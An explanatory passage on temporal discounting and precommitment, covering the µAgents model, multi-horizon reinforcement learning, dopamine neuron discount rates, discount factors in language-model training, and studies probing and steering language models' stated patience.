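| 100 in 10 steps | 0.1 | 90.4 | 45.3 |
| 50 in 20 steps | 0.0 | 40.9 | 20.4 |
| 100 in 30 steps | 0.0 | 74.0 | 37.0 |

The short-sighted µAgent always prefers the reward of 50, and the far-sighted one always prefers the reward of 100. When the rewards are near, the short-sighted µAgent's preference is strong enough to determine which has the higher average value. From twenty steps away, both rewards are worth almost nothing to it, so the far-sighted µAgent's preference determines the outcome.

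Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested the full model with a procedure that psychologists use on animals. The agent chose between two levers that led to rewards of different sizes after different delays, and they adjusted one delay until the agent chose both levers equally often. They repeated this for a range of fixed delays and plotted the adjusted delay against the fixed one. An exponential discounter produces a line with a slope of 1, because adding a step to both delays doesn't change its preference. They instead found the slope expected of a hyperbolic discounter, which equals the ratio of the two rewards.

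They also tested whether each µAgent needs its own table. When all the µAgents shared one, the agent discounted hyperbolically over a single long wait but exponentially when the same wait was split into ten short situations. With separate tables, it discounted hyperbolically in both cases. A shared table combines the µAgents' values into a single number after every step, so their differences in patience are lost before the next step.

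### The same idea in a deep network

Fedus and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks. Their network first turns its input into a shared internal description of the situation. A separate small output layer for each discount factor then computes action values from that description, and each layer learns with its own γ by ordinary temporal-difference methods. The agent combines the results in a weighted sum that approximates the integral:

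Q(s, a) ≈ sum over i of (γᵢ₊₁ − γᵢ) × w(γᵢ) × Qᵢ(s, a)

with w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1). It then takes the action with the highest combined value. The chosen k fixes the weights, whereas the mixture that Samiei and colleagues proposed learns its weights for each situation. To keep learning stable, the researchers also set an upper limit on γ, which makes the far end of the curve slightly too low.

They first tried the method in Pathworld, a simple environment where the agent's only decision is which path to follow. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i, so path 3 takes nine steps and gives a reward of 3. In each test episode, the environment draws a hidden risk of death from the distribution in Sozou's argument, with k = 0.05, and the agent may die at any step. The researchers trained the agent without this risk but with hyperbolic discounting, to see whether the discounting alone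 would prepare it for the danger.

The agent's estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 to 2.809 for agents with a single discount factor. A γ of 0.975 identified the best path but misjudged the value of others. Under the hyperbolic formula, path 2 is worth 1.67 and path 9 would be worth 1.78. An agent with a γ of 0.975 values them at 1.81 and 1.16, so it would wrongly choose path 2 if these were the only two paths.

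The advantage shrank when the agent's assumption about the risk was wrong. The error rose to 0.493 when k was twice its true value, and to 0.814 when k was half its true value, a larger error than the best single discount factor gave. When the researchers drew the risk from a uniform distribution with the same average, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, close to the 0.266 of an agent with a γ of 0.975. A hyperbolic curve therefore helps when the guess about the risk is poor, but a well-tuned single γ can do almost as well.

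The researchers then tested the method on Atari video games, using Rainbow, a strong learning agent, as the baseline. The hyperbolic version beat Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three training runs for each. Unlike Rainbow, it learned values for many horizons and acted on their hyperbolic combination. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers built another version that learned the same set of values but chose its actions using a single γ. It did nearly as well as the hyperbolic version, and the difference was not significant.

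The Atari gain therefore seems to come from learning to predict rewards over several horizons at once, which probably makes the shared layers extract more useful information from the screen. Hyperbolic choice had little chance to help, because these games contain few of the hidden, varying risks that would make it useful. Learning many horizons did not help in every game. Rainbow replays the experiences with the largest prediction errors more often, and in four of ten games this worked poorly with the extra horizons.

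### Many discount rates among dopamine neurons

Neuroscientists have looked for something like µAgents in the brain. Dopamine neurons are a natural place to look because their firing resembles the prediction error δ. If the brain used a single discount factor, all dopamine neurons should discount future rewards at the same rate.

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, trained mice to associate each of four smells with water arriving after a particular delay between 0.6 and 9.4 seconds. They recorded single dopamine neurons and measured how much each neuron's response to the smell weakened as the delay grew. Across the 50 neurons they analyzed, an exponential curve fitted better than a hyperbola. The discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A reward 3.75 seconds away keeps 2% of its value for a neuron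 one standard deviation below the average and 38% for a neuron one standard deviation above it.

The researchers also recorded 43 neurons while the same mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward. Neurons' discount factors in the two tasks correlated at 0.45, which suggests that how steeply a neuron discounts future rewards is partly a property of the cell. In an account by Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology, Masset says that researchers had previously thought this variation was noise.

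Horizons also differ between brain regions. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (Mohebi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) measured dopamine release in three parts of the rat striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions. Signals in the part most concerned with fine movements reflected only the most recent rewards, and cues for a reward a few seconds away had little effect there. Signals in the part that helps organize longer stretches of behavior reflected a much longer history of rewards. A neural network with three groups of units, set to horizons of 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds, reproduced the main differences.

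These results support the µAgents model's central assumption, that many exponential discounters work side by side. They do not show that the brain averages them to make a choice. The study measured a mouse's own discounting only by how its licking before the reward varied with the delay, and this was unrelated to the discount factors of its neurons. An earlier study concluded that single dopamine neurons discount hyperbolically. Masset and colleagues think this conclusion was mistaken because the measurement for zero delay came from rewards that arrived without a cue, and neurons respond especially strongly to surprises.

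### Removing the tempting option

An agent whose preferences reverse has a reason to restrict its own future choices. Precommitment means removing an option in advance because one expects to choose it wrongly later. People put savings into accounts with withdrawal penalties, and gamblers in some countries must set a spending limit before they can play a machine. The purchasing agent could ask the company's bank to refuse payments for spare parts until the 20% discount begins. Precommitment differs from willpower, which leaves the tempting option available.

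Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010), in *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, describe the problem with three situations:

- At P, the agent decides whether to go to C or to N. Either way, a delay follows.
- At C, the agent can take the smaller, sooner reward or wait for the larger, later one.
- At N, only the larger, later reward is available.

An agent precommits if it gives up in advance the option of a smaller, sooner reward that it would otherwise take. In experiments by Rachlin and Green in 1972 and Ainslie in 1974, some pigeons that usually took the smaller, sooner food would peck a key beforehand to remove that option. Rachlin and Green found that pigeons did this more often when the key was offered longer before the choice.

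In the simulation, the smaller reward was 10 after one step and the larger was 50 after fifty steps, with k set to 1 and a delay of 100 steps between P and the later situation. After training, the µAgents model chose the smaller reward over the larger by 5.2 to 1 when it reached C, but at P it chose N over C by 2.3 to 1.

Three other models that learn to discount hyperbolically failed the same test. The first subtracts a fixed amount, based on the average reward per step, from a reward's value for each step of delay. The second, HDTD (hyperbolically discounted temporal difference), shrinks the value at each step by an amount that depends on the average reward per trial. The third applies the hyperbolic formula once to the whole time the agent spends in a situation. Each produces hyperbolic discounting in some simple cases, but not across two successive choices.

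All three models store a single number for each situation. In the two-µAgent example, suppose the agent always takes the 50 when it can. The average value on arrival is then 50 at C and 45.3 at N. A model that stored only these averages would discount both over the same twenty steps. Any discounting rule that preserves their order would leave C ahead, so the agent would never bind itself. The µAgents model stores each µAgent's value separately. Half of C's value comes from the short-sighted µAgent and disappears over the twenty steps, while almost all of N's value comes from the far-sighted one and mostly remains. At P, C is worth 20.4 and N 37.0.

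HDTD's failure may be easy to fix. Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014) report in *Discounting of reward sequences* that the model can precommit if the reward term in its formula stands for the reward remaining in the trial instead of the trial's total. However, Alexander and Brown created HDTD, and the simulations are unpublished. The same paper also provides evidence against the model. In its experiment, 25 people valued series of three hypothetical payments of $1,000. In HDTD, a payment is worth more when others are close to it, whereas the µAgents model discounts each payment separately and adds up the results. The µAgents approach generally fitted people's answers better, which favors it as an account of human choices, although the experiment did not test precommitment.

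### When an agent should be most willing to bind itself

*Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012) highlights three predictions from its simulations. The first is that precommitment should be more attractive when the later reward is very large and very late, even if the temptation at the moment of choice is equally strong. With a hyperbolic discount rate k of 0.2, a reward of 200 in 25 steps and a reward of 100 in ten steps are both worth 33.3, so an immediate reward of 50 is equally tempting in either case. Twenty steps earlier, the 200 is worth 20, the 100 is worth 14.3 and the 50 is worth 10, so the agent has more reason to bind itself to waiting for the 200.

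Second, the effect of impatience should depend on how early the agent can commit. This table uses the same rewards of 50 and 100 as before. It shows N's value divided by C's for two agents that choose between rewards in proportion to their values, as in the µAgents model. An agent favors precommitment when the ratio is above 1.

| Steps between committing and choosing | Patient agent (k = 0.2) | Impatient agent (k = 1) |
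|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 1.28 |

At seven steps, only the patient agent favors binding itself. At twenty steps, both do, and the impatient agent favors it more strongly. Kurth-Nelson and Redish infer that treatments for addiction should offer impatient people a way to commit well in advance. But the result depends on how the agent chooses. The patient agent would take the 100 fairly often even without being bound, so it gains less from binding. If both agents always took the reward with the higher value, the patient agent would favor binding more strongly at twenty steps, with figures of 1.43 for the patient agent and 1.35 for the impatient one.

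The third prediction is that small differences in the shape of the discount curve should affect whether an agent precommits. With one set of settings, an agent made of 1,000 µAgents precommitted and an agent made of 100 did not, although their curves looked almost the same. The smaller agent lacked very patient µAgents: its highest discount factor was 0.99, compared with 0.999 in the larger agent. A reward 150 steps away keeps 22% of its value at 0.99 and 86% at 0.999. When the researchers raised the smaller agent's highest factor to 0.999, that agent precommitted too.

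They also applied the third prediction to two real people whose choices gave nearly the same k. The hypothetical choice was between $100 at once and $150 a day later, with a chance to commit six days ahead. The model predicts, from the exact shapes of their curves, that one would avoid committing and the other would commit despite being more tempted by the $100. If this is right, a single estimate of k poorly predicts whether someone will use a savings lock or a gambling limit. By 2012, psychologists had no established laboratory test of precommitment in people, so these remained predictions.

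### What an agent would pay for a lock

In 1999, the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin distinguished between naive and sophisticated decision-makers. The preferences of both reverse over time, but only sophisticated decision-makers foresee the reversal. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman applied the distinction to planning agents in 2016. Naive and sophisticated planners value situation C differently.

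Twenty steps before the choice, a naive planner prefers the reward of 100 and assumes it still will later. It therefore values C at 14.3, the same as N, so a lock seems useless and it gives up no reward to get one. When it reaches C, it takes the reward of 50 instead.

A sophisticated planner works backwards. It first calculates that at C the 50 will be worth 50 and the 100 only 33.3, so it will take the 50. It therefore values C at 10 and N at 14.3. It would give up as much as 4.3 of immediate reward for a lock, or as much as 30 of the later reward, since 70 in thirty steps is also worth 10.

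The µAgents model falls between the two. With a k of 0.2, an agent that chooses each option with probability proportional to its value takes the 50 only 60% of the time, so C is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 14.3, or 11.7. The agent would therefore give up as much as 14.3 − 11.7, or 2.6, to precommit.

The sophisticated planner would buy a lock only if the smaller reward were between 33.3 and 71.4. Below 33.3, the planner would wait for the 100 without a lock. Above 71.4, the planner would want the smaller reward even from twenty steps away.

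The penalty for undoing the lock must also be large enough to stop the agent from escaping it later. At the moment of choice, the agent values the 50 at 16.7 more than the 100, so it would accept a penalty of up to 16.7 to escape, and a penalty of 5 would not stop it. The agent must also be offered the lock early enough. With fewer than five steps left before the choice, it already prefers the 50 and would refuse even a free lock.

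Foresight does not help here without a lock, because a sophisticated planner that reaches C with both options available takes the 50, just as the naive one does. Bundling is one remedy that needs no external lock: the agent treats its present choice as settling a whole series of similar ones. Suppose the choice between 50 and 100 comes up every twenty steps and k is 0.2. Over a series of seven choices, always taking the 50 is worth more, but over a series of eight, always waiting is worth 79.9 and always taking the 50 is worth 78.4. An exponential discounter would gain nothing from bundling, because it ranks every pair in the series the same way. Bundling works only if the agent treats the series as binding, because the immediate 50 is still worth more to it than the delayed 100 when it considers that choice alone.

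### Whether precommitment needs foresight

The µAgents model precommits without planning. It has no representation of its future self, only tables of values learned from experience. Whenever the agent reaches C and takes the smaller reward, it updates the value of C. After enough visits, this value reflects how the agent usually behaves there, and at P the agent values N more than C. Kurth-Nelson and Redish therefore classify the model as sophisticated, although it learns to precommit from its mistakes.

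The simulation shows that an artificial agent can precommit without foresight. Such an agent cannot bind itself in a situation it has never experienced, however, because it has to give in to the temptation repeatedly before the value of C reflects the habit. A planner that can predict its own behavior could bind itself on the first occasion, which matters if giving in even once would do serious harm.

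It is less clear how people and animals precommit. One explanation is that a single habit-learning system contains many discount rates, and precommitment emerges as it does in the µAgents model. Another is that a slower, deliberate system predicts that a faster one will take over when the temptation arrives, and acts first to prevent this. The faster system might be habit or a Pavlovian bias, which is a tendency to act in response to a reward cue whether or not acting is beneficial.

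An agent with several systems can reverse its preference without hyperbolic discounting. Suppose the deliberate system discounts exponentially with a γ of 0.95. At the moment of choice, it values the 100 at 59.9 and prefers it to the 50. If the sight of an immediate reward adds 15 to the 50, the total is 65 and the agent takes the 50. Twenty steps earlier, the 50 is out of sight, so nothing is added to it. The deliberate system values the 100 at 21.5 and the 50 at 17.9, so the agent would choose a lock. An observer who saw only the reversal could not tell this agent from a hyperbolic one, but the remedies might differ. Hiding the 50 until it was too late to take it would help the first agent without changing its discounting.

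Kurth-Nelson and Redish suggest several ways to test whether precommitment is a learned habit or depends on deliberate planning. If it is a habit, it should persist despite distraction, require repeated experience and be most common among steep discounters when the delay before the choice is long. It should also be harder for people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the brain's habit-learning circuits. If it depends on planning, distraction should disrupt it, people should be able to precommit in new situations, and steep discounters would probably be worse at it.

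The pigeons' behavior fits the habit explanation, since they had plenty of practice with the choice before they could switch an option off, but it doesn't rule out planning. Rats at a difficult choice point seem to run through possible routes mentally before moving, so simple animals may look ahead too. In people, there is some evidence for planning. For example, they sometimes give a friend their car keys before a party without having driven home drunk before. The two explanations are compatible, and Kurth-Nelson and Redish wrote in 2012 that it was still unknown how far precommitment depends on insight.

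## How language models choose between sooner and later rewards

For the agents in the corridor, the discount factor γ shaped what they learned, which reward they preferred and how far ahead they looked. In a language model, these three things are separate. Developers choose a discount factor for training. The finished model will also pick one if someone asks it to choose between $80 today and $85 in five months. When the model works as an agent, it may look many steps ahead or hardly at all, regardless of the discount factor used in training or its answer about money.

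### Discounting during training

Developers mainly use two forms of reinforcement learning on language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second network learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to write answers that this network scores highly. In training on reasoning tasks, a program typically checks whether the final answer to a math or coding problem is correct. In both forms, a time step is usually one token (a word or piece of a word), and the main reward comes once, at the end of the answer.

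If an answer has T tokens and earns a reward of R, its discounted reward at the first token is γᵀ⁻¹R. With γ at 0.999, a correct answer worth 1 would count for 0.61 if it took 500 tokens and for 0.14 if it took 2,000. Developers rarely want to penalize length this way. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1, which is mathematically safe because every answer ends. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports the same for virtually all RLHF, where the reward is a judgment of the whole response. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains that a γ of 1 avoids putting long answers at a disadvantage to short ones. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes this setting as common practice in training on reasoning tasks, and *ChatR1* (2025)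 also uses it to train a model that searches for information during a conversation.

With a discount factor (γ) of 1, later rewards count as much as sooner ones, but only until the answer or task ends. Nothing that happens afterward counts toward the reward. If a coding agent earns its reward when the tests pass, training doesn't reward it for writing code that will be easy to maintain next year, unless the tests or the judge check for that.

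A discount factor (γ) below 1 discounts rewards by the token, not by the day, so it would not teach a model to prefer money today over money later. Its direct effect is to shorten responses. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments in which the reward for a correct answer was multiplied by γ once for every token of reasoning. On grade-school math problems, this shortened one model's responses by 22% and another's by 13%, with almost no change in accuracy. On four harder tests, the responses of a larger model, Phi-4, became 33% to 43% shorter. Its accuracy rose on three of the tests and fell by about one percentage point on the other.

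If γ is too low, however, the model gains by answering before it has worked the problem out. Suppose it can reason for 200 tokens and be right 80% of the time, or for 600 tokens and be right 90% of the time. The longer attempt is worth more only if

0.9γ⁶⁰⁰ > 0.8γ²⁰⁰, so γ⁴⁰⁰ > 0.89, so γ > 0.9997

With a discount factor γ of 0.999, the short attempt is worth 0.65 and the long one 0.49. The researchers saw this trade-off in a small model, which became less accurate as they lowered γ. They also warn that if a model changes too quickly under discounting, it can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason, so they limited how much each round of training could change it.

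*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that lowering the discount factor γ for the correctness reward made the model switch between approaches more often and quickly give up on any that did not seem to lead straight to an answer. This is the best evidence here that a training discount can make a language model behave impatiently, although only within its written reasoning. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) suggests that reasoning models may still need some discounting, and mentions the possibility of pairing different discount rates with instructions such as "Work as quickly as possible".

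### The money questionnaire

Psychologists often measure patience with a 27-item questionnaire that Kirby and colleagues published in 1999. Each item offers a smaller sum today or a larger sum later. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) gives $80 today or $85 in 157 days as a typical item. Under the hyperbolic formula, a person is indifferent between the two if k is (85/80 − 1)/157, or about 0.0004 per day, so anyone who takes the $80 has a higher k. Another item offers $31 today or $85 in a week, and only someone with a k above about 0.25 would take the $31. The person's estimated k is the value that best fits all 27 answers.

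Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave the questionnaire to a Gemini model, a Claude model and two versions of Qwen3, an openly available model from Alibaba. The Qwen3 versions have 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They also asked the Qwen models to answer as a heroin user, because Kirby and colleagues had found that heroin patients discount more steeply than other people. The last column of this table is calculated from k.

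| Respondent | k per day | Value today of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| People without a drug problem | 0.013 | $72 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $57 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin user | 0.0041 | $89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $95 |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin user | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | $95 |

The claim that language models discount less steeply than people depends on the method of measurement. On the questionnaire figures, all the models are several times more patient than people. The researchers also applied a second method to the same questions. For each question, they kept the immediate sum fixed and varied the later one, up to twenty times the immediate sum, to find the amount at which the model switched from "now" to "later". Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 questions, and the median k from those switches was 0.018, seven times the questionnaire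 estimate. This is also above the figure for people, although that figure comes from the standard questionnaire, so the two are not strictly comparable. Qwen3-8B switched on only eight questions, with a median k of 0.057.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering had opposite effects on the two sizes. Qwen3-4B favored immediate money so strongly that it switched to the later reward on only 10 questions instead of 26, and on 3 instead of 24 when it played a heroin user. It chose $31 today over $85 in a week, citing possible inflation, and still chose the $31 when the later sum was $620. Its average k nevertheless fell from 0.076 to 0.043, because the average excludes questions on which it never switched.

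With Qwen3-8B, written reasoning raised the number of switches from 8 to 12 but hardly changed the average k. The "paradoxical patience" that the researchers report for this model appeared only when it reasoned as a heroin user. In that role, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, often explaining that waiting would help its recovery. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today. Texts about recovery praise self-control, and the model probably reproduced that theme instead of the behavior of patients.

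The reasoning did not reliably explain the answers either. When the choice was between $47 today and $924 in 160 days, Qwen3-4B's reasoning favored the $47, and its answer matched. When the later amount was $925, the reasoning was almost the same and still favored the $47, but the model answered "later".

### Instructions, delays and premiums

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether models change their preference when told to. They gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents to 13 over the list, and the model had to name the first question on which it would wait. They then repeated the test with an instruction to be future-oriented or present-oriented.

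Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both trained in reasoning, shifted their choices roughly as far as the task allowed. They also chose sooner payments when told to imagine a disaster and later ones when told to act as a finance minister. GPT-4o shifted in the wrong direction, discounting more steeply when told to think of the future. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer every time, and the smaller of two Llama models gave scattered answers. This test measures how well a model follows an instruction about patience, which is useful in an assistant, but it is weak evidence of how patient the model is without such an instruction.

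The answers also varied widely between models. In explanations the researchers published, a Grok model switched at 19 cents, which implies a k below 0.0026, and a DeepSeek model switched at 14 cents, which implies a k between 0.018 and 0.024. The Grok model is far more patient than the people in the table and the DeepSeek model less so, although people usually discount small sums more steeply than large ones.

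Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, looked for a more basic feature of discounting, which is that a longer wait should require a larger reward. They varied the delay d and the premium r, the percentage by which the later sum exceeded the sooner one, and fitted the model's choices with

probability of choosing later = σ(b₀ + b_d·d + b_p·r)

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model is indifferent when the sum in brackets is zero, so the premium it requires is −(b₀ + b_d·d)/b_p. In normal discounting, delay makes waiting less attractive (b_d is negative) and a premium makes it more attractive (b_p is positive), so the required premium grows with the delay.

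Qwen3-4B required a smaller premium for waiting as the delay grew. A person with that pattern might want 20% extra to wait a month but only 10% to wait a year. No positive discount rate, exponential or hyperbolic, produces this. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the normal pattern, though it discounted only weakly over short delays. Tak and colleagues had let Qwen3-4B reason before answering, so a lack of reasoning does not explain its reversed pattern. In other tests, such reasoning generally made models' choices more consistent.

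### An investment that pays out too late

When a question sets a deadline, some answers are wrong regardless of how willing one is to wait. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and asked for the greatest benefit within a stated time. If that time is two years, only the $20,000 arrives in time. The researchers gave 30 models the same 960 prompts, covering every combination of ten time conditions, eight ways of framing the situation, three larger sums ($100,000, $300,000 and $500,000), two label styles and two orders of the options.

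The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year option.

| Stated time | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% | 94% | 88% |
| 6 months | 0% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 92% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

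The study's main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B that answers without a separate reasoning stage. When the deadline was one to five years away, it chose money that could not arrive in time on about half the prompts, because it was following the order of the options. Swapping them reversed its choice in at least 94% of cases, and its answers best fit a rule of picking whichever option came first. The size of the larger sum had almost no effect. The older Qwen3-4B mistakenly chose the ten-year option more often as the deadline moved from three months to five years, as if any longer deadline favored the longer investment.

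Only the large commercial models, including Claude models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Most of the open models of about 4 billion parameters or fewer scored below 50%. The researchers argue that the Claude models succeed by a crude rule, choosing the sooner option for any time under ten years. But that rule is correct for these two investments because the larger sum arrives at exactly ten years, so a model that reasoned perfectly would also switch sharply at that point. Changing the payout dates would distinguish the crude rule from correct reasoning. The smaller Claude models' answers at 20 and 50 years depended on the order of the options, which is better evidence of a weakness. Claude Opus 4.7 answered consistently at those times, more so than GPT-5.4.

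Without a deadline, choosing the ten-year option does not require much patience. Turning $20,000 at six months into $100,000 at ten years requires a return of about 18% a year, and turning it into $500,000 requires about 40%. An investor who discounted the future at 15% a year would choose to wait in every case. The order of the options alone also produced some apparent preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 94% of the time when it came second and 17% when it came first, for an average of 55%.

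### Finding and shifting the preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the source of these choices inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The model passes text through 36 layers, each of which produces a set of numbers called activations. The researchers first trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to tell from these activations whether an answer was oriented to the short or the long term. The best probe, at layer 26, was right 99.2% of the time. This accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it to choose.

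To test that, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. The prompts in one pair differed only in a sentence setting a time limit of eight months. The model chose $20,000 in six months when the sentence was included and $500,000 in ten years when it was not. The researchers then reran the prompt that lacked the sentence, replacing the activations at one layer with those from the other run. This had little effect at layer 20 but switched the choice almost completely at layer 24. Across 71 pairs, patching the part of layer 24 that moves information between positions in the text had the largest effect.

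This is good evidence that the copied activations influence the choice. But calling the result "localized" overstates it, because the region on which four methods agreed runs from layer 17 to layer 35, more than half the model. The region also isn't specific to time, since a probe could detect errors in a chain of reasoning from it. When the researchers repeated the patching on other Qwen3 models, patching the most important layer had a much weaker effect in models of 4 to 14 billion parameters than in the smallest ones, which suggests that larger models spread the computation more widely.

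The researchers then tried to change the preference by steering. They took the direction in the activations that separated long-term from short-term answers, multiplied it by a chosen strength, and added it at one layer while the model ran. This worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers before the one where the probe read the preference most accurately. They measured the effect as the average difference in log-probability per token between the long-term and short-term answers on 20 prompts. At layer 22 and a strength of 50, this score rose from 0.17 to 1.39, a 3.4-fold increase in the odds of the long-term answer (e^1.22 ≈ 3.4). If that increase had applied to a whole choice that began at 50:50, the model would have picked the long-term option 77% of the time, but a score per token does not show how often the choice would actually change.

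Steering also changed the model's free writing. When asked what a team should focus on in a crisis, the model wrote about resilience and shared purpose if steered towards the long term, and about deadlines and urgent communication if steered towards the short term. Another language model rated such answers on a scale from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). At layer 22 and a strength of 50, long-term steering raised the average rating over 13 prompts by 2.2, and short-term steering lowered it by 4.0. Nobody checked these ratings against human judgments. The output became incoherent at a strength of 60, not far above the setting that produced these changes.

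### From stated patience to patient action

The results above give several reasons to doubt that an agent with a low k on the questionnaire will wait for the better deal. Qwen3-4B's estimated k rose sevenfold when the researchers changed how they asked the questions, although its weights, and any discount factor used in training, stayed the same. The later version of that model chose the long-term investment 96% of the time when timing did not matter, but could not apply a two-year deadline. The older version erred by strongly preferring the larger sum.

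The large commercial models did much better, but the prompt gave them two options to choose between, with dates. An agent in the middle of a task has to notice that it could wait, work out what it would gain, and then refrain from acting immediately. Whether agents do this has to be tested separately, by observing their actions.

A questionnaire about money also means something different when a language model answers it, because the model will never receive the money or wait the 157 days. People's choices are often hypothetical too, but people have experience of waiting and spending, and researchers can compare their answers with other behavior. In *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?*, for example, people with a higher k tended to be less willing to wait according to another measure of impatience, with a correlation of −0.34. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked a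 DeepSeek model to explain its choice, it answered that it had no use for money and had modeled how people commonly decide. That explanation is plausible, but it is generated text, and Qwen3-4B's contradictory explanations are a reason not to rely on it.

The questionnaires show what a model is likely to tell a user who asks whether to save or spend, and whether its advice would change if the user listed the options in a different order. They can also test whether a model can imitate a particular kind of person, which matters to researchers who want to use models in place of human participants. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model failed this test when it imitated a heroin user.

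An experimenter could test whether the answers predict behavior by giving the purchasing agent the questionnaire and then a real order to place, with 3% off today or 20% off next week. The experimenter would vary the supplier's reliability and the date when the factory needs the parts, and repeat the comparison across many models. If models with a low k waited more often when waiting was the better choice, the questionnaire would be a quick way to screen them. None of the three studies of stated preferences ran this test. The agent would also need a tool for scheduling a later purchase, because many language model agents run only when a person or program starts them. Without such a tool, an agent might buy today only because it has no way to return next week.

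## Acting too early when a reward is in view

A choice between $80 today and $85 in five months tests which reward an agent prefers. But an agent can learn that waiting brings a larger reward, prefer to wait, and still act too soon. The problem is then in how it turns learned values into actions, so changing its discount factor may not help.

In 1968, Brown and Jenkins lit a key shortly before giving pigeons food, and the birds began to peck the key, although the food came whether they pecked or not. The next year, Williams and Williams changed the rule so that a peck at the lit key cancelled the food. The pigeons pecked less but did not stop, so they lost food they could have had by doing nothing.

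An ordinary learning agent would not keep doing this. It has no built-in preference among actions, so an action that never earns a reward ends up with a low value and the agent rarely takes it. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) explained the pecking by combining two kinds of learning. In instrumental learning, an animal learns which actions earn rewards. In Pavlovian learning, it learns which cues predict a reward, regardless of what it does. A cue that predicts food also makes the animal approach, probably because approaching food has usually been beneficial over the course of evolution. This tendency to act is called the Pavlovian bias.

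Their simulated pigeon learns the value of pecking, the value of withholding a peck, and the average reward v that follows the light. It withholds with probability

p = σ(μ[(1 − ω)(Q_withhold − Q_peck) − ωv])

where σ turns the result into a probability, μ sets how strongly the pigeon favors the better option, and ω is the weight of the Pavlovian pull, from 0 to 1. After long training, Q_withhold is 1 and Q_peck is 0, so the pigeon has learned the rule perfectly. With μ at 5 and no pull, it withholds on 99% of trials. It withholds on about 95% when ω is 0.2, and on only about 38% when ω is 0.8.

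Pecking also weakens the pull that causes it. The pigeon earns food only when it withholds, so v equals p in the long run. The pull is strong when the pigeon usually withholds, because the light then reliably predicts food, and it weakens as the pigeon pecks more and loses food. The pigeon therefore settles on a mixture of pecking and withholding, as the real birds did.

### The go/no-go learning model

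Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, developed what became the standard version of this model for people. Each of the 47 adults saw one of four abstract images per trial, followed by a circle on one side of the screen. They could press a button for that side (go) or do nothing (no-go). Two images offered a chance to win £1, and the other two carried a risk of losing £1. In each pair, the correct response was to press for one image and do nothing for the other. Participants had to learn these rules by trial and error over 60 trials per image, and the correct choice produced the better outcome only 80% of the time.

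Participants learned to press better when they could win than when they could lose, and the reverse was true of withholding a press. Only 26 of the 47 met the researchers' standard for learning all four images.

The model gives each option a weight W:

W(go) = Q(go) + b + πV

W(no-go) = Q(no-go)

Q is the learned value of each option, and b is a fixed bias towards acting. V is the learned value of the image itself, which is positive for images that can win and negative for those that can lose. The parameter π sets how strongly that value affects the tendency to act. Both kinds of value change through prediction errors:

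Q ← Q + α(ρr − Q)

V ← V + α(ρr − V)

The outcome r is 1, 0 or −1, α is the learning rate, and ρ is how much the outcome matters to the person. The model updates V after every trial with that image, but updates Q only for the option the person chose. A softmax rule then turns the weights into probabilities, with some allowance for random responses.

The researchers compared six models, penalizing those with more parameters. People pressed too often from the start, and a constant bias explained this better than an initial bonus that learning could erase. A model in which rewards and punishments differed in strength could not explain the pattern across the four images. The model with πV did best and predicted the choices of 43 of the 47 people better than chance.

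### Acting against learned values

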